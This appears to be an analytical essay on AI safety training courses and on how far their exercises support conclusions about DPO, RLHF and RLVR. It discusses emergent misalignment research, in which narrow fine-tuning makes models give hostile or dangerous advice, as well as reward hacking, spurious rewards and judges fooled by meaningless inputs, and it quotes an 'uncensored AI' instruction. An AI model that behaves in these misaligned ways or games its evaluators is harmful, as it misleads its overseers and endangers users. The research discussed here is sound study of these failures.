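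So further fine-tuning did repair this model, at least as measured by these questions. A reader who commented on the project doubted that the optimism had anything to do with it, and asked what would have happened if the team had trained on general text unrelated to AI. Almost any new training might have made the model forget the bad medical advice.

Two details of the project favour the reader's explanation. First, the model's answers on subjects such as sharks and Shakespeare also recovered, although optimistic essays about AI contain nothing on those subjects. Second, the repair involved more training than the damage did. Counting repeats, the model processed 6,400 examples during the repair (four passes over 1,600), compared with 2,752 examples of medical advice.

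A later ARENA capstone nearly ran the missing control. In *about emergent misalignment*, the starting model gave misaligned answers 31.02% of the time. The rate fell to 0.10% after further training on good medical advice, and to 0.30% after training on text about cooking. School maths problems reduced it only to 12.53%, and in one variant with capitalised maths answers it rose to 38.83%. The type of text clearly matters, but text about cooking removed nearly all of the misalignment despite having nothing to do with the future of AI. To show that optimism has its own effect, the first team would have to compare optimistic text with cooking text of the same length, and ideally with pessimistic essays about AI. If the pessimistic essays worked just as well, that would count against the self-fulfilling explanation.

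Even "original levels" needs some care, because the team put an instruction beginning "You are an uncensored AI" before every question to the open models. A model they had used early on required it, and they reasonably kept it to make the comparisons fair. The starting level was therefore that of a Llama given this instruction, and the repaired model may only have returned to that level.

### What the judge counts

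All these results depend on a judge that decides which answers are misaligned. In the *Peer Review File* for Betley's *Nature* paper, one referee calls the set of test questions small and asks for a comparison between the judge and human raters. The referee also points out that on another 48 questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o.

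Betley's team replied that their main contribution was showing that the effect exists, and that its exact size mattered less because it varies with the model and the prompt. They had read answers themselves and broadly agreed with the judge, apart from some failures they documented. They also reported much higher rates on the 48 questions for GPT-4.1. Their reply is a fair defence of the original claim, since a model that tells a bored user to harm herself is a problem even if it does so rarely, but it is less help to a student whose grade depends on matching a particular rate.

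*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a class project at Georgia Tech, found a more specific fault in how emergent misalignment is judged. Students fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on ordinary datasets, including customer support, finance and fiction, and the usual judge reported emergent misalignment. When the students read the answers, they found that many had other problems instead. The model trained on fiction answered a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling comic story, and a model trained to write database queries answered with database queries. Another model's answer about electrical sockets showed only a lack of knowledge.

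The students argue that an answer should count as emergent misalignment only if it reflects a general change in the model's behaviour. When a model trained on risky financial advice answers "What is your wish?" with an investment tip, it is just bringing up the topic it was trained on. They rewrote the judge's instructions to describe the training data and exclude such cases, and the measured rates of emergent misalignment fell. The finance and fiction models then showed only traces of it, on certain types of question.

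Their stricter judge also has a weakness, because the categories overlap. One of their models advised a user to take a dangerous dose of a sedative, which is equally harmful to the user whether it came from a general change in the model or from imitation of its training data. That model was trained on the preferred half of Anthropic's HH dataset, which Stanford's students use for DPO, and the students note that the better of two answers can still be bad.

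Jan Betley replied to the project and largely agreed. The original judge already had a special label for irrelevant code, which made sense only for models trained on code. Betley then separated the question "Is there EM?" from "How strong is EM?" To answer the first, a researcher can look for clear cases by hand, and it doesn't matter much if she reports 15% when the true rate is 5%. But to claim that one model is *more* misaligned than another, she has to make sure the difference doesn't come from answers of the wrong kind.

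The ARENA repair is a comparison of this second sort. A model trained on nonsensical medical answers may give nonsensical medical answers to open questions, and the usual judge could count many of them as misaligned. Training on essays about AI would then lower the score by shifting the model's answers away from medicine. Reading 20 answers from each stage would take less than an hour and give some idea of how much this mattered.

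### Is safety training fragile?

A learner who has turned a polite model into a hostile one for a few dollars may well conclude that safety training is fragile. This prediction is an inference from the design of the exercises, but people with more experience have drawn similar conclusions. Tennant and colleagues write that fine-tuning a model for misalignment is "easier than we believed", and one of Nature's referees thought the findings showed that alignment is more fragile than people had assumed.

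They have a point, since the fine-tuning was cheap and its effects spread far beyond the training data. The exercise can also teach students that a safety test can miss a failure. According to Betley and colleagues, models trained on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests, so a student who gave such a model Stanford's 100 harmful requests might see a good safety score and not notice the problem.

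The same observation counts against the simplest version of the fragility story, in which fine-tuning just strips away the safety training. If it did, the refusals should have disappeared first. Betley's team also fine-tuned other models to comply with harmful requests, and those models complied without becoming broadly hostile. The team found emergent misalignment even in a base model that had never had safety training. The title of another replication, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, gives the opposing view, and the second referee suspected that the training was undoing RLHF. The base model is the best evidence against this view, although the team could test it only by placing the questions inside a programming task, where insecure code and hostile answers are hard to tell apart.

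A single successful run also can't show the limits of this fragility. Betley's team cites OpenAI researchers who mixed good and bad examples and found that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, while 25% bad examples was enough for medical advice. A developer with a few bad examples in a large dataset is in a very different position from a student whose examples are all bad. Developers can also try to protect a model during fine-tuning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests four ways to do this, one of which penalises KL divergence from a safe model, much like the penalty that keeps GPT-2's output readable in ARENA's full-stop exercise.

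If a little cooking text can undo the damage, the damage was fragile too. A more careful conclusion is that a short round of fine-tuning can greatly change a small model's behaviour in either direction. That should worry anyone who lets strangers fine-tune a model, but it provides much less evidence about how a safety-trained model behaves when nobody has changed its weights.

### A failure that somebody chose

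Teachers choose emergent misalignment because it is striking and because others have already reproduced it on cheap models. Suppose researchers fine-tuned models on 100 narrow datasets and five of them caused broad misbehaviour. A teacher would probably set one of those five as homework. Every student could then reproduce the failure, and a student who knew only her own course might think that narrow fine-tuning nearly always has this effect, when only 5% of the datasets did. Real exercises are selected in a similar way. Turner's team designed their datasets to produce the effect, and few teachers would set an exercise in which a model learns to write secure code and otherwise behaves as before.

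Students could see some of this selection if they also ran the comparisons that came out negative. A good candidate is the model trained on insecure code that users had asked for. Its training answers are the same as those of the model that misbehaves, but the misbehaviour doesn't appear. A student who ran both would know one condition under which the failure goes away.

According to *New ARENA material*, learners doing ARENA's regular exercises write their own judges and have to explain a failed steering experiment they are given. Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it runs to push its behaviour in some direction. The task is easier than finding an unexpected failure of their own, because the learners know that the experiment failed and that somebody has an explanation. They still have to think about mechanism instead of matching a chart.

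Without this preparation, results can be untidy, as replications outside courses show. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to reproduce, with open models, a related finding that models that learn to cheat on their training tasks become misaligned more broadly. The models cheated consistently, but serious misalignment appeared only on some of the tests. In *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, the researcher fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on the insecure code with the original settings, expecting harmful advice on everyday questions, but the model wrote code instead.

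## What training programmes record about their participants

Teachers could ask learners whether such exercises leave them thinking that safety training is fragile, or that DPO works. Several programmes survey their participants, and these surveys are the closest thing to direct evidence about alignment courses. But the organisers rarely ask participants how likely they think a method is to work, or whether a higher score could be due to chance.

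### Four runs of ARENA

ARENA publishes the most detailed figures. Its participants fill in one survey before the first day and another on the last day, rating themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). In ARENA 7.0, which ran in January and February 2026, the average rating of the 29 participants rose from 4.0 to 7.0 for reinforcement learning and from 4.5 to 7.9 for evaluations, the tests that measure what a language model can do or tends to do. Confidence in designing evaluations rose from 6.4 to 9.3. The pattern was much the same in ARENA 5.0, 6.0 and the latest run, 8.0.

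| Run | Participants | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Designing evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 (April–May 2025) | 28 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 9.0 |
| 6.0 (September–October 2025) | 27 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 5.2 → 8.7 |
| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | 29 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 6.4 → 9.3 |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 26 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 |

The starting average for evaluations is doubtful. Elsewhere in its report on the 6.0 run, ARENA gives it as 3.9, which matches the previous run's figure and may have been carried over from it.

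In the two broad subjects, the average rose by 2.6 to 3.6 points every time, which is too large and regular a rise to be chance. Participants probably had good reason to feel more able. In the 8.0 run, their confidence that they could implement RLHF with a ready-made PPO program rose from 4.6 to 8.5, and they had just spent a week on reinforcement learning with teaching assistants available to help. But this rating covers only their confidence that they could get the code to run, so it doesn't show whether they believed RLHF makes models safer.

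The ratings for designing evaluations matter more here, because people need to design evaluations to find out whether a safety technique works. After one week of study, participants in the 8.0 run rated themselves 8.1 on average. But some told ARENA they wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Participants also often found that these exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track.

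ARENA doesn't report how the people who asked for this guidance had rated themselves, so they may have been the least confident participants. But a confident participant could also have asked for it, because the single rating for "designing evaluations" covers both building an evaluation and interpreting its results. She may know how to write the questions, send them to a model and collect the scores, but not know whether a six-point difference means anything.

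### Judging the first answer by the last

After the 6.0 run, some participants told ARENA that they had rated themselves too highly at the start because they hadn't yet known how much there was to learn. If a participant rates herself 4 in January and 7 in February, but by February realises that she started at 2, the surveys show a gain of 3 points, although by her later standard she gained 5. ARENA connected this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves because they don't know enough to see what they lack.

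In the 7.0 run, ARENA therefore added a question to the final survey about how accurately, in hindsight, participants had assessed their own knowledge five weeks earlier. Roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves or been about right. If the overestimates and underestimates were of similar size, they would roughly cancel out in the average.

ARENA repeated the question in the 8.0 run. This time, most participants thought their first rating had been broadly accurate, a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and only two thought they had overestimated. By their own judgement, the average gain measured that summer was if anything slightly too large, whereas the earlier worry was that the measured gain was too small.

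This question comes closer to measuring calibration than any other in the surveys, because it asks participants whether an earlier judgement was right. But participants assess their own January ratings, so anyone who leaves the programme overconfident will judge that earlier rating by an overconfident standard. Nobody checks the February ratings, though an outside test could. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test before admitting them, but its reports include no comparable test at the end of the programme.

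A low self-rating is hard to interpret on its own. When participants in the 7.0 run rated themselves higher at the start than earlier groups had, ARENA thought this fit its impression that the group was very strong. The next group's starting ratings were lower, but ARENA did not take this as a sign of weakness. It suggested that the group's many doctoral researchers from outside AI safety were especially aware of how much they had yet to learn. Both interpretations may be right, in which case the same low rating can come from a beginner or from an expert in another field, such as epidemiology, who recognises the gaps in her knowledge.

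### Who gets in, and who is missing

For the 8.0 run, ARENA selected about 6% of applicants through the coding test and interviews. Eight of the 26 who finished had already worked or done research in AI safety. ARENA advertises in narrow channels and prefers people who are likely to go into safety work. Such people might have learned a good deal in five weeks without ARENA, and there is no comparison group to show how much.

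ARENA asks participants to estimate how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. In the 8.0 run, the average estimate was about 9.6 weeks for the whole programme but only 1.3 weeks for the week on evaluations. If the second estimate is right, anyone who worked through the notebooks alone could have gained most of what the evaluations week taught. Many people never do, however, and one participant said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

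*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* openly questions whether participants would have done as well without the programme. Its author, a former participant and teaching assistant, wanted to replace the exercises with week-long research sprints. The proposal argues that ARENA works largely as a signal, because it selects able people whom other programmes then recognise as able. At least four people from ARBOx, the two-week Oxford bootcamp based on ARENA, had gone on to competitive fellowships, but the author's hunch was that they would have had a very good chance without ARBOx.

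ARENA's programme lead replied that the same four careers could equally show that a structured course makes people better applicants. In unpublished work, ARENA had also found that attending made a difference to applicants on the margin of acceptance. The lead conceded that signalling could explain this too, and gave the difficulty of separating the two explanations as a reason for surveying people at the start and the end.

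The surveys help only partly. A line on a CV can't directly make someone feel more skilled at reinforcement learning, but acceptance by a selective programme might. Another former participant wrote in the discussion that the most valuable gains were confidence, the validation of getting in, the people and the surroundings, and that practice in solving set problems had not improved research much. This is one person's recollection, but it describes one way self-ratings could rise more than skill.

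An organiser who had worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx also answered. Participants agreed strongly, at 9.15 out of 10 on average, that the course had helped them develop technical skills for AI safety, and much less with statements about its value as a signal. Of the 19 people who answered a survey on the second run, 14 were happy with the length and the other five would have preferred a longer course. The organiser considered the signalling story "at best incomplete", but warned that self-reports at the end of a programme can mislead and said a six-month follow-up was under way. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) opened applications for a fourth run that summer.

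ARBOx's 9.15 is weaker evidence than ARENA's figures because it has no baseline. Participants estimated how much the course had helped at the end, just after spending two intense weeks with people they liked.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) describes a university course with a before-and-after survey much like ARENA's, with eight questions about confidence. Because the study had one group of students and no control condition, the paper presents the results as preliminary signs of what students feel they learned, "not as causal evidence of instructional effectiveness". ARENA acknowledges that self-assessment is an imperfect measure, but it also uses the same kind of ratings to support its claim of "transforming participants from beginners into competent practitioners".

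Training programmes can check participants' careers more easily than their feelings. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* compares how many participants worked on AI safety at the start of the course with how many did so later. This comparison is useful to funders, but it doesn't show whether participants judge alignment techniques accurately, because someone can build a career on a technique while badly overestimating how well it works.

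### What Harvard's students wrote

In Barak's course at Harvard, 44 students (68%) returned the official evaluation and 35 (54%) gave an overall rating, which averaged 4.43 out of 5. The head teaching assistant sent out a separate form, which 21 of 69 people (about 30%) answered, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. Those who did not respond may have thought differently from those who did.

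The official form included an open question about whether the course had changed students' views on AI and its safety, including how much the subject mattered and how well things would turn out. About a dozen students answered. Several now thought the field more important or more approachable, and a few said their views had hardly changed.

Only a couple of the answers mention particular methods or results. One student had been strongly committed to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and now saw other routes to safety. Another said the course had reaffirmed a long-held view that the main risk is people not understanding how AI behaves, and gave emergent misalignment as an example. The entry test was to reproduce emergent misalignment, so it may have strengthened that view. No student wrote that safety training was fragile, but they weren't asked about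 it.

Some students wanted to argue more. One complained that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and thought it should do more to encourage students to question guest speakers' work. The complaint appears twice in the evaluation in almost the same words, so it probably comes from one person. Responses to the head teaching assistant's form suggest that other students agreed. The summary, which ChatGPT wrote and the teaching assistant lightly edited, reports a "reasonably strong desire" for more time to question guests and more encouragement to challenge contested claims, but gives no count. On the official form, 27 of 29 students said they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics, so they seem to have lacked time and encouragement more than permission to disagree.

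Barak had anticipated part of this in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, written during the term, where he noted a potential conflict of interest because he also works on OpenAI's alignment team. He was inviting speakers from other organisations and expected students to tell him how well he had managed this. He also valued letting students present failed experiments, because these may teach researchers more than a finished product does.

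People are unlikely to develop well-calibrated judgement without finding out when they were wrong. In the evaluation, students rated the feedback on their work at 3.59 out of 5, lower than any other part of the course, and one group had not been sure how closely its results had to match the published ones.

### Beliefs that somebody could check

*ARENA 2.0*, by O'Rourke and McDougall, describes an early run of ARENA with three goals, the third of which was to improve participants' "inside views", meaning their own reasoned opinions about different approaches to alignment. Participants would use their projects to test whether theories held up in practice, and the exit survey asked how they had changed their minds. But the organisers found success on this goal hard to measure, because "there isn't really a 'correct' belief here". They assess their success on the first two goals but not on the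 third. By 2025 ARENA had dropped the third goal from its criteria for success, which were now to find good participants, teach them skills, introduce them to the community and speed up their careers.

O'Rourke and McDougall have a point about large questions, such as whether interpretability is the most promising line of research. Experts disagree about these, and a course that marked students on them would be testing for loyalty. But many smaller questions do have answers, such as whether an improvement in a safety score usually reappears under a new seed.

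No published study appears to have measured what people believe about alignment methods before and after training in them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a related survey of AI experts. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI on work that people can't easily check, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Knowledge of the field is therefore associated with beliefs about risk. But the survey took place only once, and people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to learn the term. The survey also doesn't cover whether any method works.

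A programme could measure such beliefs with three questions, all of which ask for a probability:

1. *You trained a model with DPO, and its safe answers rose from 30 to 41 out of 50. If you trained it again with a new seed, how likely is it that at least 36 answers would be safe?* Staff can find out by training 20 models. If 14 of them reach 36, the best answer is about 70%, and a class that says 95% is overconfident.
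2. *Here are two models' scores on the same 50 prompts. How likely is it that the models had different training, and not just different seeds?* Staff would ask this about ten pairs, half of each kind. For each pair they square the gap between the learner's probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. A learner who always says 50% scores 0.25, one who can tell the pairs apart scores closer to 0, and one who is confident and often wrong does worse than if she had admitted she couldn't tell.
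3. *Suppose a company used the same method on a model with 70 billion parameters. How likely is it that a skilled user could get a harmful answer out of it within an hour?* Few courses could check this, but they could see whether the answers change. A short exercise with a small model and plainly worded requests provides almost no evidence about it. If the average fell from 80% to 50% after the exercise, learners would have concluded far more than they had tested.

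For the third question, staff also need to know whether the exercise, rather than the morning's lecture, caused the change. They could pick half the class at random to answer just before the notebook and have the other half answer just after it. This provides a comparison group without turning anyone away. If answers typically lie about 25 percentage points from the average, staff could detect a shift of roughly 20 points in a class of 26, or about 10 points among the 110 participants in the four ARENA runs combined. ARENA wouldn't need a new survey, because its participants already fill in a two-minute form at the end of every day.

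## Why success in a course is weak evidence for a method

If a programme asked learners before and after an exercise how likely DPO is to work, a successful run should usually change their answers very little, since somebody chose the exercise because it succeeds. Even a real improvement can have a cause that the lesson doesn't cover. In 2025, for example, researchers found that some models' maths scores rose when they were given random rewards.

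### The run that the designer kept

A designer who wants to teach DPO in an afternoon picks a task on which a small model can visibly improve, and preference data to suit it. She tries learning rates and values of β until training is stable and fits in the time available. Before the course, she runs the whole notebook, and if the score doesn't rise, she changes something and runs it again. She may also fix the random seed so that her explanations still match the output. This is legitimate preparation. If the notebook failed for a third of the class, the teaching assistants would spend the afternoon on problems unrelated to the lesson.

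But the learner is then repeating the designer's last trial of DPO, the one that worked, rather than making a fresh one. A method that doesn't make models safer might still raise the score in, say, 30% of set-ups, by luck or for some irrelevant reason. A designer who tried a single set-up would then have a 30% chance of ending up with an exercise that seems to work. If she kept trying until one did, she would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.7⁹) of finding it within nine attempts. Once she published that set-up with its seed, nearly every learner would see the score rise.

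These numbers are invented, and alignment courses don't report how many set-ups their authors tried. Still, anyone who tests a notebook before teaching from it does some of this selection.

Bayes' rule shows how much a success should then count. Let M be the claim that the method makes models safer in general, and not only in this notebook. Let S be the event that the exercise succeeds. Then

P(M | S) = P(S | M) · P(M) / [P(S | M) · P(M) + P(S | not M) · P(not M)]

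Suppose a learner is 50% sure that a method is sound, and the exercise succeeds 95% of the time whether or not the method is sound. By Bayes' rule, her confidence after seeing it succeed should be (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5), which is still 50%.

Now suppose she doesn't think about the designer, and assumes that an unsound method would succeed only 30% of the time. She calculates 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.15) and raises her confidence that the method is sound to 76%. Her arithmetic is correct, and 30% might be the right figure for a set-up picked at random, but she is wrong to use it here because somebody picked this set-up for its result.

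Repeating the mistake makes her more overconfident. If she makes it in three successful exercises on the same method and treats each as an independent test, she ends up 97% sure the method is sound, when she should still be at 50%. The same assumption also misleads her when an exercise fails. A single failure takes her from 50% down to about 7%, although a failure that is equally likely with sound and unsound methods is no evidence against the method.

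This applies to some exercises more than others. If an unsound method would pass the designer's testing only 80% of the time, a success raises the learner's confidence that the method is sound from 50% to 54%. A student who brings her own model and test prompts, as in the Harvard assignments with a twist, is closer to running a new test of the method, so she can learn more from the result.

A teacher might choose DPO for a course because researchers have tested it and companies use it, which is a good reason for learners to think well of it. But a learner had this evidence before she ran the first cell, so it belongs in her starting estimate, which may well be above 50%. Counting it again when the score goes up would be a mistake.

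How learners in alignment courses actually reason about this is unknown. Some of them surely discount a polished notebook without needing a formula.

### Random rewards and better maths

A score can rise for a repeatable reason that has little to do with the method. The calculation, which counts an unsound method's success as luck, leaves this out. The best-documented case comes from research on mathematics rather than from a course.

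In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares a model's final answer with a known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with progressively worse ones and kept the rest of the training the same. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, of which it solved 49.4% before training.

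| An answer earns a reward if ... | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The coin toss is the hardest of these to explain. GRPO makes an answer more likely if its reward is above its group's average, and less likely if it is below. With a coin toss, good and bad answers are equally likely to be above average, so the changes should cancel out. Shao's team also tried biased coins that gave a reward 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of the time, and all of them eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. Only a coin that never gave a reward had no effect.

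They traced much of the gain to a habit the model had before training. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run any. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, made up the program's output (correctly, to many decimal places), and reached the right answer. It got 60.9% of the problems right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. After training on spurious rewards, the team's term for rewards with no useful link to correctness, it wrote code in over 90% of its answers.

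To test whether the habit of using Python caused the gain, they made the model begin each answer with a sentence proposing to use it. This raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Rewarding filled-in boxes stopped helping when only answers without Python could earn the reward. But rewarding wrong answers without Python still helped on MATH-500, so code can't explain all of the gain.

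Other model families didn't respond the same way. Shao's team trained eight more models, including versions of Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. With spurious rewards, the Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only when the team rewarded correct answers. The sentence about Python that had helped Qwen so much cut one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

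#### Four explanations

Researchers have been arguing about the cause ever since. Some suspect that the reported starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with standardised evaluations of the same models, and found that most of the papers had reported lower scores. If better prompts and sampling settings alone can raise a model's score, part of the apparent gain from training may only be the model learning the test's format. Shao's team reports a similar effect in a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, in which a "spurious prompt" improved the Qwen model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over its default prompt.

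Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and suggested that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. When they gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from that portion alone. The figures for a Llama model were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word.

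Wu's team then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of memorisation in a later Qwen model, but none in Llama or OLMo.

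Shao's team now emphasise the algorithm. GRPO shares PPO's clipping rule, which limits the relative change in a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can gain 10 percentage points before the limit applies, while one at 1% can gain only 0.2. Random updates could therefore push the model towards whatever it already tends to write, which for this model is Python. The team offered this as a hypothesis in June 2025 and made it their main explanation in the February 2026 revision.

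Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attributed the effect of random rewards to the algorithm, but in their tests, GRPO with random rewards improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. With two algorithms that lack such shortcuts, the score stayed flat on random rewards and rose only on correct ones.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject clipping as the cause. In their runs it affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the score often rose without it and sometimes fell with it. They think random rewards help models that are already strong on the problems used. As evidence, they trained a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers, and its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the unclipped training broke down. But Chen's team also report signs that both that model's base and its teacher had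 seen MATH-500, which weakens the result as an argument against memorisation. A smaller Qwen maths model didn't gain in the same way, which is better evidence for their view.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) still treat the question as open. They also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Most of the field's evidence about RLVR therefore comes from models on which random rewards can appear to work.

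### What a control run would have shown

A notebook on RLVR could easily use this model and this test. A learner who rewarded correct answers would see the score rise from 49.4% to 78.5% and conclude that those rewards had taught the model mathematics, and her notebook would contain no evidence against that conclusion.

A control run with random rewards would have taken the same model to 70.8%. Of the 29.1 points gained with correct rewards, 21.4 needed no information about which answers were correct, so the learner could no longer credit the whole rise to correct feedback. The information in the reward, which is what the lesson is about, made a difference of 7.7 points. That difference doesn't necessarily measure how much maths the correct rewards taught, because the two runs may have improved the model in different ways. With correct rewards, the model's use of Python rose at first and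 then fell as it got better at solving problems in words.

With an OLMo model, the same control would have shown little change, so the learner could have attributed nearly all of the gain to the correct rewards. A course designer who wants an impressive training curve has good reason to choose Qwen, but OLMo would give the class better evidence that correct rewards matter.

Shao's team also tested the models on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, whose problems are too recent for the models to have seen. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Together with the results on fresh arithmetic problems, this is decent evidence that RLVR does teach models something. The control shows that a large gain for one model on one old test is poor evidence for RLVR, but it doesn't discredit the method.

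In the version accepted in 2026 by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers run spurious rewards as a routine control and test several model families. Gupta and Joshi recommend the same.

None of these teams measured safety, so the size of the effect may differ in a DPO exercise, but the same reasoning applies. For DPO, the equivalent control is a run with a random half of the labels reversed. If the learner whose safe answers rose from 30 to 41 out of 50 also got 40 with those labels, the preferences would explain little of her gain. If she got 31, she would have much better evidence that they mattered, though a test that small is noisy. Valerio Pepe's experiment with everyday prompts suggests that such surprises also happen outside mathematics.

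### Settings that come with the notebook

When a learner's exercise succeeds, she has tested the method together with many choices that someone else made for her. People who have made those choices themselves know how much can go wrong.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to reproduce a 2020 OpenAI project in which a model learned to summarise Reddit posts. It lists more than 20 details that matter, many of them tiny, and the code still runs when a programmer gets either of the following two wrong. The first is the filler token that programmers add to short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. They commonly reuse the token that marks the end of a text. Because the training code ignores filler, it then ignores the real endings too, and the model may never learn to stop. The second is dropout, a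 training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. If a programmer leaves it on, the model gives the same text a different probability each time, which makes the KL penalty and PPO's ratios unreliable.

Even with all the details right, the outcome depended on model size. Huang's team trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds and the same learning rate throughout. A GPT model acting as judge preferred the best large model's summaries to human ones nearly 80% of the time. Two runs of the smallest model earned higher rewards, after subtracting the KL penalty, but the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these models had started leaving out the spaces between words.

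The reward model may have been part of the problem. At the smallest size, it agreed with GPT-3.5 about which summary was better only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. A two-hour exercise requires a small model. A learner who encountered PPO in one of those two runs might have dismissed it, while a learner given the 6.9-billion-parameter model would have been impressed, even though both used the same method and learning rate.

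That was in 2024, and learners today rarely have to find such settings by trial and error. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402* tells them to start with a learning rate of 0.00001, groups of four answers and a KL penalty of 0.05, and warns that without a penalty the model may exploit the reward, lose general abilities or repeat itself. The advice is useful, but it makes it easy to miss how wide the choice is. The tutorial lists learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and the penalty is off by default.

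Group size affects what the model learns from, as well as how much computing the training takes. The tutorial takes eight answers, three of them correct, and splits them into groups of different sizes. One of the correct answers gets an advantage of 0.5 in a group of two, 0.75 in a group of four and 0.625 in a group of eight. With groups of two, the first pair contains only wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from it. The tutorial's version of GRPO also omits the original's step of dividing each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. Thinking Machines give good reasons for this, but a learner who reports that "GRPO works" may not know which version of it she ran.

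The choice of model can even reverse what a class learns about a method. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on some of the training questions, so that right answers counted as wrong and vice versa. With 40% of the questions flipped, one Qwen model still reached 72% on MATH-500, against 76% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped. A class using the Qwen model would conclude that reinforcement learning works despite bad labels, while a class using the Llama model would conclude that bad labels make it fail.

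Another study in the survey used a model judge to assign rewards. Training on maths problems collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their seed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. A designer who happened to start with one of the other five seeds would have had a working exercise and no reason to investigate further.

### What a guaranteed result is good for

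People who write exercises could fairly reply that they want to teach learners to implement the method, not to test it. A known result helps with that. Because DPO is already known to work on the exercise, getting the expected result is good evidence that the learner's code is correct, but weak evidence about DPO itself.

Suppose half of all first attempts at an exercise contain a serious bug. Correct code succeeds 95% of the time, because the designer made sure of it, and buggy code succeeds 10% of the time. If a learner's run fails, the chance that her code has a bug is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%, so she knows to check her code. In a new setting that nobody has tested, even correct code might succeed only half the time. If the other numbers stay the same, the chance of a bug after a failure is only 64%, and she may spend a week searching for a bug that doesn't exist.

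Professional researchers need working examples for the same reason. Huang's team could compare their own model with OpenAI's original, and noticed that the original's summaries always ended properly within 48 tokens. They inferred that OpenAI had probably given any unfinished summary a fixed low score, which they could hardly have guessed from a failed run of their own.

A first course should mostly use exercises that are known to work, because a beginner who has never seen PPO succeed can't tell whether a failure comes from an unsound method or a misplaced minus sign. But learners and teachers are wrong to treat a result that was chosen to help with debugging as evidence about safety.

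### How well safety fine-tuning holds up

To judge whether learners overestimate a method, we need some idea of how well it works. No single number describes how robust safety fine-tuning is, but research from 2025 and 2026 gives a rough standard.

Further training can undo behaviour that fine-tuning produced. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that it can make an aligned model misaligned, and training on a little ordinary text can then largely repair the damage.

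Training against known weaknesses helps, but others remain. The best recent example in Gupta and Joshi's survey concerns model judges that assign rewards, rather than chatbots. Researchers fine-tuned judges on the meaningless inputs that had fooled them, which prevented all eight of the collapses that such inputs had caused on two sets of problems. A course that tested only those inputs would have recorded a complete success, but when the researchers ran a new search against the improved judges, they found other inputs that still earned undeserved approval between 9% and 31% of the time.

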